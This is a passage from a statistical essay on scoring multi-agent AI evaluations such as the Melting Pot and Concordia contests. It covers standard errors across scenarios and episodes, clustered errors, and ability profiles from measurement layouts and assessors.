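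Evaluators still have to choose a scale for each scenario. Multiplying all the scores in one scenario by a constant, or adding a constant to them, can change the ratings. If every agent's score in X rose by 10, for example, the task player would always pick Y, and R would come first.

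## How well does the average predict performance in a new scenario?

Averages, minimums and rankings summarise scores from scenarios the agents have already played. People who rely on them usually want to know how an agent will do in situations outside the test.

An agent's average is uncertain for two reasons. It would change if the evaluators ran the same scenarios again, because each episode involves chance events and a random draw of players. It would also change if they had built different scenarios. Running more episodes reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

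### More episodes or more scenarios?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two for tests in which a language model answers a list of questions. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a large imaginary pool and asks how the model would do on average over the whole pool. The same reasoning works for scenarios. Suppose an agent's true scores vary between scenarios with variance σ_x², and its episode scores vary within a scenario with variance σ_e². If evaluators run K episodes in each of N scenarios, the variance of the flat mean is

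Var(F) = (σ_x² + σ_e²/K) / N

More episodes shrink only the second term in the brackets. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 between scenarios and 0.5 between episodes. With 51 scenarios, the *standard error* of the mean (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.050 with 4 episodes per scenario, 0.038 with 20 and 0.036 with 80. With unlimited episodes it would still be 0.035. If only those 51 scenarios matter, the standard error with 80 episodes per scenario is 0.008.

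The average would have predicted performance in new scenarios more precisely if the organisers had spread the contest's 4,080 episodes per submission over 102 scenarios, with 40 episodes each. The standard error would have fallen from 0.036 to 0.026. But adding a scenario takes more work than running extra episodes, because somebody has to train and check the bots.

Miller gives a similar example in which answers are either right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. Asking each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

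All these figures assume that future scenarios come from the same pool as the tested ones, and standard errors don't account for differences between pools. The assumption roughly held in the Melting Pot Contest, because the organisers built the public and hidden scenarios from the same classes. In Concordia, Smith and colleagues report that several participants' agents scored markedly higher in the development scenarios than in the final ones, possibly because the teams had overfitted to the development scenarios.

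### The variance of a nested mean

The formula for a nested mean takes two steps. If the scenario scores in group g are independent and have variance σ_g², the average of the n_g scores in that group has variance σ_g²/n_g. The nested mean adds up the G group averages, each multiplied by 1/G. Multiplying a quantity by 1/G divides its variance by G², and the variances of independent quantities add, so

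Var(F) = (1/G²) Σ_g σ_g²/n_g

Here σ_g² includes whatever noise remains from the limited number of episodes. For the 22 public scenarios of the Melting Pot Contest, with the same variance σ² in every substrate, this gives

(1/16)(1/3 + 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/4) σ² = 0.0538 σ² = σ²/18.6

The 22 scenarios give as precise an average as 18.6 equally weighted ones would, which is the modest loss of precision noted earlier. By the formula, another scenario would help most in Allelopathic Harvest, which has three. It would raise the figure to 20.6, while another in Clean Up, which has nine, would raise it only to 18.8. If the variances differ between groups, evaluators with a fixed total number of scenarios get the smallest error by making the number in each group proportional to that group's standard deviation.

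The next table applies the formula to the three phases of the contest, using the same invented standard deviations as before and an even split of the 51 final scenarios.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Standard error for the same scenarios | Standard error for new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 | 4 | 0.058 | 0.082 |
| Practice | 12 | 20 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Final | 51 | 80 | 0.008 | 0.036 |

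Under these assumptions, moving from development to practice nearly halved the error due to luck in the episodes. It hardly changed how much a team could infer about new scenarios, because there were fewer scenarios to infer from.

The nested formula counts only variation within substrates, which is right if the substrates will stay the same, as they did in the contest. Predicting performance on new substrates requires treating the substrates as a sample too, and there are only four.

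The invented entrant L from an earlier section averaged 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 1.3 in the four substrates. Suppose it scored the same in every scenario within a substrate. Its overall average of 0.925 would then be a perfect forecast for new scenarios on those four substrates. For new substrates, the standard error would be 0.26, because the four averages have a standard deviation of 0.52. L's lead of 0.025 over H, which scored 0.9 everywhere, would be useless for predicting which team would build the better population for a fifth substrate.

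### Scenarios that resemble one another

The formulas so far treat scenarios as independent draws, but test designers often produce them in families. Reading tests, for example, ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for such data. For a flat mean s̄ of n scores, the formula adds the products of deviations for every pair within a cluster c:

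SE²(clustered) = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about three times as much. On MGSM, which poses the same maths questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and on RACE-H, another reading test, only from 0.46 to 0.51. (*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data it comes from questions that share a passage.)

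In Clean Up, five of the nine public scenarios involve reciprocators, so an agent that handles one of them well probably handles the others well too. Suppose the scores on these five have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 and the other four scenarios are independent. If each scenario's score has variance σ², the variance of the Clean Up average is σ²(9 + 20 × 0.5)/81, where 20 is the number of ordered pairs among the five. An average over only about 4.3 independent scenarios would have the same variance.

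The nested mean was less precise than the flat mean in the earlier comparison, but it is more precise when the reciprocator scenarios are correlated. The nested mean of the 22 scenarios is then as precise as a mean of 16.3 independent scenarios, compared with 15.1 for the flat mean. The flat mean loses more precision because it gives the five similar scenarios more weight.

Episodes of one scenario are an extreme case of a family. If evaluators treated the contest's 4,080 episodes as independent, the invented standard deviations would give a standard error of 0.009, a quarter of the correct figure for new scenarios. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers like this and recommends averaging the answers to each question first.

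### What the published intervals cover

The 95% confidence intervals that Trivedi and colleagues give for the leading 12 teams overlap so little that they probably reflect only the variation between reruns of the same scenarios. With the standard deviations used above, an interval for reruns extends 0.015 on either side of the score, and one for new scenarios extends 0.07. Twelve of the wider intervals would avoid overlapping only if the scores spanned more than 1.5 points, which is unlikely because the standard deviation across the 26 submissions that Tešić and colleagues analysed was only about 0.33. The intervals are therefore good evidence that rerunning the same 51 scenarios would produce much the same ranking, but weaker evidence that 51 different scenarios would.

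Smith and colleagues report a mean score of 0.426 for the Concordia Contest, with a standard error of 0.005, although the average in one of the 14 scenarios was close to 0.9. If the scenarios count equally, the other 13 must average about 0.39. Even if all 13 had exactly that average, the standard deviation across scenarios would be 0.14 and the standard error for new scenarios would be 0.036, seven times the published figure.

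The published error therefore cannot include the choice of scenarios. A 95% interval that did include it would have to be wider than about 0.35 to 0.50, because several other scenarios had averages above 0.5. Leaving out the easiest scenario would lower the overall mean by nearly 0.04, far more than you would expect from the published error.

### Comparing two agents

Overlapping intervals are also a poor way to compare two agents that have played the same scenarios. If a scenario is hard for both, it lowers both averages but not the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If both agents' scores have variance σ² and correlate by r across N independent scenarios,

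Var(F_i − F_j) = 2σ²(1 − r)/N

If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.25 across 51 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.050 when the scores are uncorrelated and 0.035 when their correlation is 0.5. Miller expects positive correlations on most question-and-answer tests, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In a multi-agent evaluation, however, one agent may do well with altruists and another with free riders. If the correlation between their scores is −0.5, the standard error rises to 0.061.

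Smith and colleagues compared the Concordia entrants with the baseline, rational_agent, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between scenarios. Only five entrants did significantly better than the baseline. As they describe it, the model shifts all agents' scores up or down together in each scenario, so it does not account for some agents being better suited to particular scenarios.

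A reliable lead on average may be a poor predictor of which agent will do better in a single new scenario. Suppose one agent's true average is 0.1 higher than another's, both have a standard deviation of 0.25 across scenarios, and their scores are unrelated and normally distributed. The agent with the higher average will score higher in only 61% of new scenarios.

### Predicting one scenario at a time

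The prediction errors cited earlier as a rough measure of consistency also show how well an average predicts single scenarios. For each of eight teams, Trivedi and colleagues set aside 10% of the scenarios and predicted the team's score in each from its average in the others.

They compared this baseline with two kinds of model. An *assessor* is trained to predict an agent's score from a description of the agent and the scenario. Their assessor used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and its inputs were the submission, the substrate, and four tags for resident mode, visitor mode, defence and flexibility. A *measurement layout* is a Bayesian model that estimates an agent's abilities and compares them with the demands of each scenario.

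The table shows the typical error of each method, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Team | Its own average | Measurement layout | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.35 as printed, probably 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

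The winner's squared error under the baseline was 0.048, so its average missed its score in a single scenario by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 51 independent scenarios, that spread gives a standard error of only 0.03 when the average is used to predict the winner's average over many new scenarios. Testing ten times as many scenarios would cut the standard error to 0.01, but the prediction for any single scenario would still miss by about 0.22.

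A team's average score predicts its score in a single scenario well only when its scores are similar across scenarios. The average was therefore least informative about teams 1 to 4, at the top of the ranking, because their scores varied the most.

The printed squared error of 0.120 for team 11 is probably a misprint for 0.012, as noted earlier, because the smaller value fits the column's printed average. This evidence is not conclusive, since the printed averages for the other two methods are also slightly too low for their columns. But Tešić and colleagues later found that neither assessors nor layouts predicted this submission better than its mean score did, which would be strange if the mean missed by 0.35 (the square root of 0.120).

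For the other seven teams together, using the layout to predict scores reduced the average squared error by 38%, and the assessor reduced it by 69%. So the scores follow a pattern, and a few facts about a scenario are enough to predict them considerably better than the average score does.

Each team's result is based on only about 15 predictions, from three repetitions with about five scenarios each. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error based on 15 of them has a standard error of about 37%, so the winner's 0.048 could easily have been 0.03 or 0.07. That is too imprecise to rank the first four teams in the table.

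The assessor's task may also have been easier than it seems. It was trained on data from all eight teams, whereas each layout used only one team's scores. Unless the organisers set aside the same scenarios for every team, the training data included other teams' results in some of the scenarios the assessor had to predict. No such results exist for a scenario that no agent has played.

### Inferring abilities from scores

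In their reanalysis of the contest, Tešić and colleagues fitted a measurement layout to each of the 26 submissions. They left out the substrates and used seven demands that a scenario may make: visiting, convention following, reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure and prosocial newcomers.

For each demand j, the model gives a submission an ability θ_j between 0 and 1, which is its chance of meeting the demand. A further number, the *base chance* ρ, applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors:

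Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λ_j = θ_j if the scenario makes demand j, and λ_j = ρ if it does not

Actual scores scatter around Λ. The fitting procedure starts by treating all values of each ability as equally likely, then uses the scores to narrow them down. For example, if a submission does badly whenever reciprocity is required, its estimated ability for reciprocity falls.

For one of the winner's submissions, the estimates are 0.837 for the base chance, 0.974 for visiting, 0.570 for convention following and 0.416 for reciprocity. For one of team 5's submissions, they are 0.808, 0.676, 0.674 and 0.633, in the same order. The next table shows the scores these values imply, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

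| Demands of the scenario | Winner | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Visiting | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Convention following | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Visiting and reciprocity | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The model predicts that the winner will do better as a visitor than in a scenario with no demands, because its visiting ability is higher than its base chance. It also predicts that team 5 will outscore the winner where reciprocity is the only demand. The averages alone would put the winner ahead in every row.

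Estimates like these are the basis for the finding mentioned earlier that the top entries did especially well without prosocial demands, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and convention following. The base chances range from 0.82 to 0.85 for the top three teams and are 0.76 for team 10.

The evidence on reciprocity is plausible, at least for the winner. The winner's three submissions all have estimates between 0.41 and 0.42, which fits its rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its players apparently defected whenever they could. The finding about base chances is less informative because the base chance enters the prediction for every scenario that lacks at least one of the seven demands. An entry with high scores overall will therefore tend to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

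The names of the abilities should also be read with caution. Trivedi and colleagues had tagged the scenarios with 16 demands, some of which always occur together. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism are tagged in exactly the same scenarios, as are teaching and sanctioning. An estimated ability to cope with time pressure could therefore equally be an ability to choose partners. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, which makes the estimates imprecise. And because the model doesn't account for substrates, it may attribute poor play in one game to the lack of a social ability that the game requires.

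Tešić and colleagues kept only demands whose presence was associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. This excluded six demands associated with higher scores, although some of those may also reflect real abilities. They also chose the demands partly based on the scores, then used those demands in a model to explain the same scores.

The test of the model's predictions was probably too easy. Tešić and colleagues divided most submissions' results into 816 rows, one for each block of five episodes, and used 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. Each scenario supplied 16 rows. If they assigned the rows at random, about 13 of every scenario's 16 rows went into training, and almost no scenario in the test was new. Good predictions would then show that the model can predict reruns of scenarios it was trained on. Trivedi and colleagues' smaller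 test is closer to a test on new scenarios, because each scenario had only one row per team.

The model also ignores clustering by treating 16 blocks from one scenario as separate pieces of evidence about an ability, although they share the same co-players and rules. Its intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow. For reciprocity, it gives the winner's submission a range of 0.38 to 0.45 and team 5's a range of 0.59 to 0.68, but new scenarios with different reciprocators might move both estimates outside these ranges.

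Even on this test, the demands explained little for several submissions. Tešić and colleagues interpreted ability profiles only where the model accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the test scores. At 25%, the model's typical error is 13% smaller than the error from always predicting the mean score.

### Required abilities in Concordia

The organisers of the Concordia Contest assigned their tags while designing the tasks, before anyone had submitted an agent, so the results could not influence the tags. Smith and colleagues then estimated that five tags each lower the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

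These estimates give a developer some idea of where to start, which an overall mean of 0.426 does not. But the organisers tagged whole substrates, and they used eight tags for five substrates. Persuasion applies to every substrate except the haggling game, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how haggling compares with the rest. Coordination, hidden information and social networks apply only to the pub game, so low scores there might come from any of the three or from something else about the game. To separate these causes, the organisers would need to test each demand in several substrates, using versions of each substrate with and without it.

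Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts to the Concordia scores, with substrates and modes included. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression, and XGBoost predicted them better. Overall, the models predicted scores better than each agent's mean did, but for some agents every model did worse than the mean.

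### What a useful profile reports

A profile can show failures that a stable average hides. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had 32 AI judges with different personalities and levels of expertise talk with a chatbot, score it and note any issues. A panel of four judges gave almost the same mean score as a single judge but found 3.3 times as many distinct issues. With eight judges, score reliability reached 82% of the maximum, but the panel found only 42% of the issues that all 32 judges found. Jung and Na did not independently check whether the issues were real. They also varied the number of judges, not scenarios, but a suite of scenarios can likewise give a stable average and still miss failures. If an agent fails in 5% of all situations, 14 randomly drawn scenarios will miss the problem about half of the time, and 51 will miss it 7% of the time.

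The basic content of a profile is the score in every scenario, grouped in a way that readers can interpret. Take the agent from an earlier section that had a nested mean of 0.95, a Clean Up average of 0.80 and perfect scores elsewhere. If its second failure was with a reciprocator, the Clean Up part of its profile looks like this:

| Co-players | Scenarios | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
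| Altruists | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn-takers | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocators | 5 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Free riders | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number of scenarios matters as much as the average. With a single free-rider scenario, we can't tell whether the agent fails with free riders in general or only with these three bots. Two or three new scenarios with other free riders might settle that, but more episodes of the same scenario would not. For the reciprocators, the average of 0.84 is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.16.

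A low score may only mean that a scenario is hard, so readers also need to see how other agents score in it. The background players' returns should also appear alongside the focal score.

A profile that reports abilities should state how many scenarios require each one, how many substrates those scenarios span, and which other demands always come with it. Readers could then see that the contest's time-pressure ability might be something else.

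Evaluators can test whether the profile predicts performance better than the agent's plain average by holding out whole scenarios and comparing the two predictions. The layout reduced the typical error from 0.22 to 0.18 for the contest's winner, but it was no better than the average for team 6. When a profile fails this test, the strengths and weaknesses it shows may be noise, and the average is the safer forecast.
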